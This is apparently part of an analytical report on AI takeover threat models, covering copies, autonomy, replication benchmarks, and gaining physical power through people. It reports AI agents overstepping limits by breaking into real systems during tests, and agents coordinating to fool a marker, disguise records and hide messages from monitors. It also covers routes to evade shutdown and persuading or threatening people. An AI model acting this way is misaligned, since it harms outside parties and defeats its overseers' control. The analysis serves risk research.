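Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expected millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

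A million copies running at 50 times human speed can do as much total thinking as 50 million at human speed. The faster group has an advantage when each step depends on the one before, because it can do a year's reasoning in about a week. It could also revise a plan several times while a government was arranging a meeting. Its speed would help much less when it had to wait for a delivery, a laboratory test or a person's reply.

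### The Navier–Stokes team

In September 2026, a large team of AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI had set its agents to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it took 88 hours from when the first agents started for a group of about 10,000 to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

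If the group accounted for all of that, each agent sent about 270 messages and produced 13 million tokens. At a human rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, that is 54 working days of thought in less than four days. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model.

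The result is good evidence that thousands of copies can contribute to one difficult problem, but people did much of the coordinating. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems and showed them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller team on the same problem, so the run does not show that 10,000 agents were necessary.

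The Navier–Stokes run provides even less evidence about hostile coordination. OpenAI gave the agents their goal and a way to communicate, and nobody was trying to stop them. Copies plotting against people would face problems that the run didn't test. They would have to agree on a goal that nobody had assigned, hide their messages from monitors, and judge how many others would join in, since one copy that acted too early could expose the rest.

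The run does show that people would find it hard to supervise such a team. The agents sent more than eight messages a second on average, far too many for a person to read, so other AI systems have to do most of the monitoring. That is a weakness if the monitors would side with the agents.

### Switching off the computers

Copies run only while their computers have power, which the owner of a data centre can cut. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs would probably still find somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent or buy the servers in their own names. Copies inside a company's data centre could fake the signs of normal work. If AI systems already operated military drones, they might be able to defend a site themselves, or they could strike a deal with a government. Until they had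 such a place, they would mostly behave well, just as people planning a revolution avoid hopeless attacks.

Karnofsky says that a huge population of AIs could fit into a small space, possibly underground. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the chip maker's GB300 systems can run about 61,000 agents per megawatt on NVIDIA's benchmark. At that rate, a million agents would need roughly 16 megawatts, much less than the largest AI data centres use. Karnofsky's 300 million would need roughly 4,900 megawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Better chips will reduce both figures, but for now a population small enough to hide is much smaller than the 300 million that makes his argument frightening.

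People could instead run only a few copies. Karnofsky thinks this might be even more dangerous, because a single escaped AI could multiply across the world's many computers with little competition.

He also doubts that warning signs would save humanity, since civil wars and revolutions break out quickly despite them. A reader objected that people would also mobilise quickly, because a takeover would be bad for almost everyone. That depends on people recognising the threat while they can still do without the systems involved. Shutting down one suspect model causes little disruption when few people use it, but much more once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it, and officials who are unsure of the danger may delay the shutdown.

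### Rival AIs

Many companies and governments will have advanced AI, and their systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky argues that having many separate systems doesn't help if their goals differ from humanity's and they are willing to cooperate with each other. The total numbers and resources on each side would then decide the outcome.

Readers asked Karnofsky why the AIs would cooperate. One suggested that even a small difference in goals might set two powerful systems against each other, and that their rivalry could give people time to react. Karnofsky answered that his essay was about what would happen if AIs did unite. He added that if developers built all AIs in similar ways, there was a reasonably high chance that the AIs would share many goals or find it easier to work with each other than with humans.

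According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. With OpenAI's share of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate, a company could run about 3 to 26 million agents on the best models. Copies of one company's model would therefore start out heavily outnumbered by other AIs, as well as by people. To win by numbers, they would have to recruit other AIs or take over the computers running them, and any AI they approached could report them.

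### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines that every copy of Claude Fable 5 is as clever as Einstein. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Suppose a plan has a fatal flaw, and each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. Ten independent reviewers would all miss it about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰), but ten copies of an AI that think identically would all miss it 30 per cent of the time. In a conflict, people who found a trick that fooled one copy could probably use it on the others.

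Trammell thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to modify than brains. This would remove the weakness of copies thinking alike, but it could also make a takeover harder to coordinate. Karnofsky expects AIs to cooperate largely because they are alike, and copies that have learned to think differently might also want different things.

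### Work that more copies cannot speed up

Some work has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers can do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Steps like these limit the overall speed-up, as waiting for experiments does in AI research.

Dividing the work can even make the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Teams whose members worked separately also amplified errors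 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work.

The members of each team in these tests shared a computing budget equal to the single agent's. Karnofsky's copies would each have a full budget, so they would lose less by splitting the work.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the size of teams building web applications from 1 agent to 32. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and then rose, which they attribute to coordination overhead. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, but coordination can become harder as teams grow because a team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. OpenAI's mathematicians evidently avoided this problem, since their agents sent only about one message for every 18 pairs. Eight is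 therefore not a general limit, and the useful size of a team depends on the model, the task and the way the work is organised.

Copies of an AI should be easier to organise than people. Trammell points out that they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training. He expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. The same limit applies to the growth Karnofsky imagines, in which AIs do research that lets more AIs run. If methods of dividing research improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, growth will accelerate more slowly than simple models predict, and it might level off at a fast but steady rate.

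In a takeover, thousands of AI copies could search different networks for security flaws or talk to different potential helpers at the same time, without needing to consult each other much. But building a factory or testing new equipment takes a series of physical steps that extra copies cannot skip. Having many copies would therefore help AI systems gain access and influence before it helped them gain machines of their own.

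## Autonomy: long tasks, self-replication and acting outside instructions

The agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem ran for 88 hours with nobody approving each step. But people had chosen their goal and supplied their computers. The agents had a lot of autonomy in one respect and little in others, because autonomy has four parts:

- permission to act without a person's approval
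- the ability to finish long tasks
- persistence, which here means the ability to keep running and to make working copies of itself
- the pursuit of goals that nobody set

A system can have one form of autonomy without the others. A stock-trading program has permission to buy and sell but does nothing that requires long planning. The Morris worm, which a student released onto the internet in 1988, copied itself to thousands of computers but could not plan. An AI that spends days on a proof may need its operator's approval for every message it sends. An agent may also adopt a goal nobody gave it, such as fooling the program that marks its work, and still stop for good when the test ends.

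Different catastrophes would require different parts.

| Catastrophe | Permission | Long tasks | Persistence | Goals nobody set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty system with launch authority starts a nuclear war | Yes | No | No | No |
| A person uses AI to plan a mass killing | No | Helpful | No | No |
| People gradually hand their decisions to AI | Yes | Yes | No, because owners keep the systems running | No |
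| An AI takes power against human resistance | No, if it can evade controls | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a person ordered it |

Only a hostile AI takeover requires nearly every kind of autonomy. An AI could help disempower humanity while doing exactly what its owners asked, and a ban on unsupervised agents would do little to stop a murderer who needs only advice from an AI.

### Levels of autonomy

Published scales usually measure only one or two of these parts. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels from a 1990 model of intelligent control. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set. At level 2 it can adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. The paper calls an AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight.

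The main alternative is the six-level scale for driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for AI agents. It measures how much supervision a vehicle needs, and a car at the top level needs none. The two scales can rate the same system very differently. A driverless taxi ranks near the top of the driving scale because nobody supervises the journey. It ranks no higher than level 2 on the three-level scale because it adapts to traffic but takes its destination from the passenger.

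The scales differ because people use the word "autonomy" in different ways. Adewumi and colleagues explain that in philosophy it is the ability to decide one's own goals. In AI it usually means that no person intervenes in real time. Neither scale covers persistence, which is what made the Morris worm a problem.

Level 3 is also hard to apply when an agent chooses its own way to meet an objective that its operator set. For example, an agent told to pass a test might decide to break into the marking system. Whether the agent set its own objective makes no difference to the company whose system it attacks, but it affects what the agent does afterwards. An agent that aims only to pass has no reason to continue once it has passed, whereas one that aimed at control would keep going.

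### How long a task AI can finish

The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, which METR calculates in five steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describe these steps.

1. METR collects tasks that a program can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. For some tasks METR uses an expert's estimate instead.
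3. The AI attempts each task several times, with tools and with limits on time and tokens.
4. Software and human reviewers check the results for cheating.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the 50 per cent time horizon.

A curve of this kind has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

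Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the AI succeeds on 92 per cent of one-hour tasks but 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is 3 hours.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split up, so it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as separate one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

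#### The figures and their uncertainty

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40.

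Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year, so it grew less than fourfold each year.

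The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were all too high or too low by the typical difference between two people's times, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the newest figure of 40 hours could mean a true horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

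The longest tasks cause most of the problems with these measurements. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just 5 of those. In a March note, METR (2026) calculated that the choice of tasks alone often made the results uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates.

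Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also does not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Current horizons are far longer than 30 minutes, so this does not explain their recent growth.

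#### What a long horizon would mean for a takeover

A takeover plan that required ten tasks in a row, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would work about once in a thousand attempts. An AI can retry when a failure does no harm, as when a program crashes on its own computer, but it may not get another chance if the failure alerts the victim. Retrying also does not help with tasks the AI cannot do at all. Of the tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

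METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and little need for background knowledge. METR therefore compares their lengths to the time they would take a new employee rather than someone who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons are therefore probably a fair guide to an AI's ability to break into computers, a task similar to those METR uses. They are a much weaker guide to its ability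 to win over a government or keep a conspiracy secret.

### Autonomous replication

An AI that can finish a week's work still depends on whoever runs it, unless it can also run copies of itself on computers that its developer does not control.

To do this, an AI would first need computers. It could break into other people's, or it could pay for them, which would mean earning or stealing money and passing the identity checks of banks and cloud companies.

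The AI would then need a working copy of itself. It could copy its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on chips with enough memory. Or it could copy only the agent program, which is small, and connect it to a model that a company hosts. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) expects theft of the weights to become less central as more of an AI's ability comes from the computing it uses while it works. An agent that relies on a hosted model is easier to copy but easier to stop, because all its reasoning passes through one of a few cloud companies.

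Finally, the copies would have to recover from failures. Cloud companies close suspicious accounts, money runs out, and software stops working after an update. A population of copies grows only if each one sets up more than one working successor, on average, before it fails or somebody removes it. With an average of 1.2, a single copy becomes about 38 after 20 generations, while with an average of 0.8, the population almost certainly dies out.

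RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tested these abilities separately. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families and cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers and get weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with making copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

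SOCK, an academic benchmark from later in 2025, uses five command-line tasks to rate separately whether a model can produce a running copy of itself and whether replication persists across different computing environments. Models did poorly at persistence, partly because they lost track of earlier information and partly because groups of agents made bad decisions together.

Both results are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates GPT-5, and the longest time horizon has grown more than tenfold since GPT-5. Better long-task ability should reduce some of the obstacles, such as keeping a copy running. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues still judged that no AI had fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and acquire resources, but they thought the gap was closing rapidly. Within weeks, there was better evidence from a source other than a replication test.

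### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. Companies run these tests without the safeguards they put on their public models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described the Claude cases, and the company added a fourth case in September. An outside firm had built the exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

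One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the record.

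In the case that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model with stronger hints that the setting was real, but its behavior did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

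The incidents are also evidence of what the models can do. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work without human intervention. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an account. It tried to find money to buy one but failed, then found a way to register without a phone. It therefore got around an identity check, one of the main obstacles in RepliBench, but did not overcome its lack of money. It did not try to copy itself anywhere.

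Other companies had similar cases. Meta's model hacked another company after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, blames human error by the firm running the test. The models reportedly took no information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

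#### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, and published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

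OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, intending each to work alone, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They worked out how to produce the right answers but believed that an automatic marker would check their methods, so large groups tried to fool it. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the marking worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

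This is much better evidence about hostile coordination than the Navier–Stokes run, because no person organised it. The agents settled on a goal that nobody had assigned, using a message board that OpenAI did not know about (Fortune, 2026). One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

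The incident also shows how a project can outlast the agents working on it. Each agent's run eventually ended, but the messages remained, and agents that started later picked up the work. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run. But the project depended on OpenAI to keep starting agents. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended, and the attack had produced little that would help fool the marker. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

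Outside a laboratory, the supply of new agents might not run out. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison quotes, points out that personal AI assistants could pass messages through email and shared documents in the same way, which would give them the ingredients of a computer worm. Only the instructions would have to spread, since people would already be paying for the assistants and the computers. Tests of whether a model can copy its own weights would not detect this kind of spread.

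#### How far these incidents were from a takeover

None of the known incidents was an attempt at takeover. The Claude models pursued no goal beyond their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic found no coordination between them and no attempt to conceal evidence. OpenAI's agents, however, worked together and falsified records. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues assessed contained actions that an agent had disguised, but the agents' reasoning about these disguises always concerned the automatic marker, not human investigators. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs for the sake of an experiment, which a system trying to stay in operation would have avoided.

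Most of this reassurance comes from the agents' goals, which could change from one model to the next. An agent with larger ambitions could use the same ability to break out of isolation, recruit other agents and alter its records. An agent that gives up its own run for the group may be no threat by itself, but a group of such agents could be a more serious opponent than a group whose members each protect themselves.

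Companies were also slow to notice. Google confirmed the May break-ins in September, and Anthropic did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. To check for others, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found none as serious. A model that took more care to avoid detection could go unnoticed for longer.

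### Withholding autonomy

In principle, an AI that can act only with a person's approval can do no harm unless somebody lets it. This approach does not require anyone to know the AI's goals, which nobody can yet check reliably. Adewumi and colleagues accept AI with some autonomy but argue that people must always oversee it. They reject any date after which full autonomy would be acceptable, because some of their arguments do not depend on how advanced AI is. They also think an AI at level 2, which does not set its own goals, could threaten humanity's existence if it controlled lethal weapons without oversight, so preventing AI from setting its own goals would not be enough.

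The break-ins provide some support for this approach, since Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But they also show that stating or intending a limit does not enforce it. Claude's instructions said there was no internet access, and OpenAI wanted its agents to work separately. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

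Approval also depends on the judgement of whoever gives it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But an AI monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. A hurried human reviewer could make the same mistake.

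The most common objection is that competition will lead companies to give AI agents more autonomy. Suppose an agent does a week's work in a few hours and takes 500 actions. A person who spends two minutes checking each action needs nearly 17 hours, or about two working days. A competitor that checks only ten of the actions needs 20 minutes. The careful company loses much of what it hoped to gain from the agent, even if everybody agrees that its approach is safer.

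People may also hand control to AI agents without meaning to. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, found that as agents prove useful, their operators review the work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. In December 2025, an agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. An agent that an institution has legitimately deployed can exceed its intended role in this way using only abilities that AI systems already have. Bollinger and colleagues consider this a nearer danger than an agent escaping.

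Commercial pressure can also encourage caution, since break-ins and outages are expensive. After the incidents, Anthropic tightened its monitoring and set requirements for outside firms that test its models without safeguards. It also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

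But companies can tighten security around their tests while giving agents more responsibility in their ordinary work. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in in August 2026. By then, Claude was leading far more of the company's research than in February, by Anthropic's own measure.

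## Physical power through people, networks, weapons and robots

The AI models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did all their damage inside computers. An AI that set out to overpower humanity would also need people, machines or weapons to act for it, and it would start with none of its own.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks most stories of AI takeover fail on the question of physical power. In his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, he accepts that AI will eventually match people at mental work and may surpass them, but argues that controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources. His example is Leo Szilard, a physicist who realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible. Szilard could not build one in his garage, so he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to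 sign it. The Manhattan Project later employed tens of thousands of people, and President Harry Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs.

Lee returned to the subject in 2025 with *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book repeatedly compares a contest with superintelligence to chess against a machine. Lee replies that chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies, which would not want to give up what they have. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to the book's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. It argues that understanding and acting are separate capacities, and that merging them assumes from the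 start that a clever enough AI will be powerful.

Karnofsky had already answered this kind of objection in his Cold Takes essay. He argued that AIs without bodies could recruit people, operate machines remotely, earn money from research and trading, sign contracts digitally and pay by bank transfer. If they gathered enough weapons and allies at their own headquarters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

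Lee and Karnofsky agree that an AI would begin without physical resources, but disagree about how hard it would be to acquire them in secret and keep control of them. Szilard's story supports Lee mainly on control. His letter helped to start one of the largest engineering projects in history, so an idea can have enormous physical effects through other people even if its author has no say in the result. An AI that wanted to rule would have to keep control of whatever it started, but one that only wanted destruction might not.

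80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists seven techniques an AI could use to gain power and notes that they could all interact. For instance, an AI could use stolen money to pay workers, who could then set up machines. The techniques that lead to physical power use people, networked infrastructure, weapons, vehicles and robots.

### People

#### Hired workers

To hire somebody, an AI needs money, a way to pay and a way to explain the job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all the physical abilities of a human, such as driving cars and moving objects. But the agent gains these abilities only if the worker believes its account of the job, agrees to do it and does it properly.

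Andon Labs, a company that looks for ways AI agents fail, has tested how well an AI can manage people. It leased a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and a connection to the internet. Luna's task was to turn the empty space into a profitable business. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It offered some applicants a job after one 5-to-15-minute phone call, and did not always mention that it was an AI unless they asked, according to The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that at a café Andon Labs also runs with AI, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held the interviews and made the offers by itself.

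Luna was much worse at managing people than at finding them. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs staff told it to look up its own rules. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 on sale, and it picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shop front. By August 2026 the shop had not made a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so an agent running on a newer model may not make the same mistakes. Luna's dependence on Andon Labs is more informative. People supplied the lease and the money, and the lab legally employs all the shop's workers.

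An agent without such a sponsor could look for workers online. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks, and it reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software, but people can use the same channels, so this does not prove that an AI posted them on its own initiative. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the tasks drew almost 51,000 applications.

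Very little work seems to have followed. The site listed 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of them had no worker listed. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. RentAHuman has since described some live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, on the website of its investor Y Combinator. The early figures show that many people will apply for work without knowing whether the employer is human, but not that agents can get difficult jobs done this way.

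Workers on such a site see a task's description but not its purpose, so they could contribute to a crime without knowing it. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules for spotting suspicious tasks. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm, but the site was not using any such screening.

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is a much larger test of what anonymous employers can achieve, although people rather than AI run it. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 people who took part. About 95 per cent were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence, and their main motive was money. Recruiters found many of them online, and some did not know they were working for Moscow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's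 *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026).

An employer can therefore get some workers to commit serious crimes without ever meeting them. But amateurs make mistakes and attract attention. The authorities have reportedly prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), and Poland's security service believes Russia is turning to organised crime networks instead. Failure would also be riskier for an AI than it is for Russia, because the Russian state survives when the police arrest a saboteur, whereas an AI's developer might shut it down if its plot were discovered.

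#### Persuasion and threats

Lee doubts that casual workers would be enough, because an AI would need co-conspirators who help for months or years and hide it from their friends and families. An AI has no old friends to recruit, and people trust old friends more than strangers. It also cannot meet anyone, and conversations in person tend to persuade better than calls or emails.

Evidence on AI persuasion has grown considerably since he wrote that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something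 unrelated, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. A test of charitable giving had a similar result. People could donate part of a £1 bonus, and compared with those who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

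The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI would probably lose much of its advantage on the telephone too, because it cannot talk faster than the other person can listen. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked the same people again after five to ten months.

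That decline supports Lee, since a conspirator who loses interest endangers the plot. But the participants had only one conversation with a stranger. An AI that talked to somebody every day could renew the effect, and the experiment did not test whether loyalty would develop.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Most of this effect was on people who already sympathised with the cause, and the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An AI might therefore do better to look for people whose goals are already close to its own than to convert opponents.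 However, signing a petition involves far less effort and risk than helping an AI against humanity would, and the researchers were paying people to take part.

The number of people who know about a plan matters as much as their loyalty. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away in any month. Twenty people would have less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year (0.98 to the power of 240), while three people would have about an 89 per cent chance of keeping it for two months. Large, long conspiracies of the kind Lee describes are therefore fragile, much more so than a short plan that uses a few helpers and some workers who know nothing worth revealing.

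An AI could also threaten people. Karnofsky mentions as possible targets political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs, whose cooperation could be more useful than that of thousands of hired workers. To make a credible threat, an AI must already have something that can hurt the target, such as a damaging secret or control of a machine. A threat also gives the target a reason to call the police. There is little evidence about how well threats would work. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) cites tests in which Anthropic researchers found AI systems willing to kill to survive, but these tests did not measure whether people would give in.

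### Networked infrastructure

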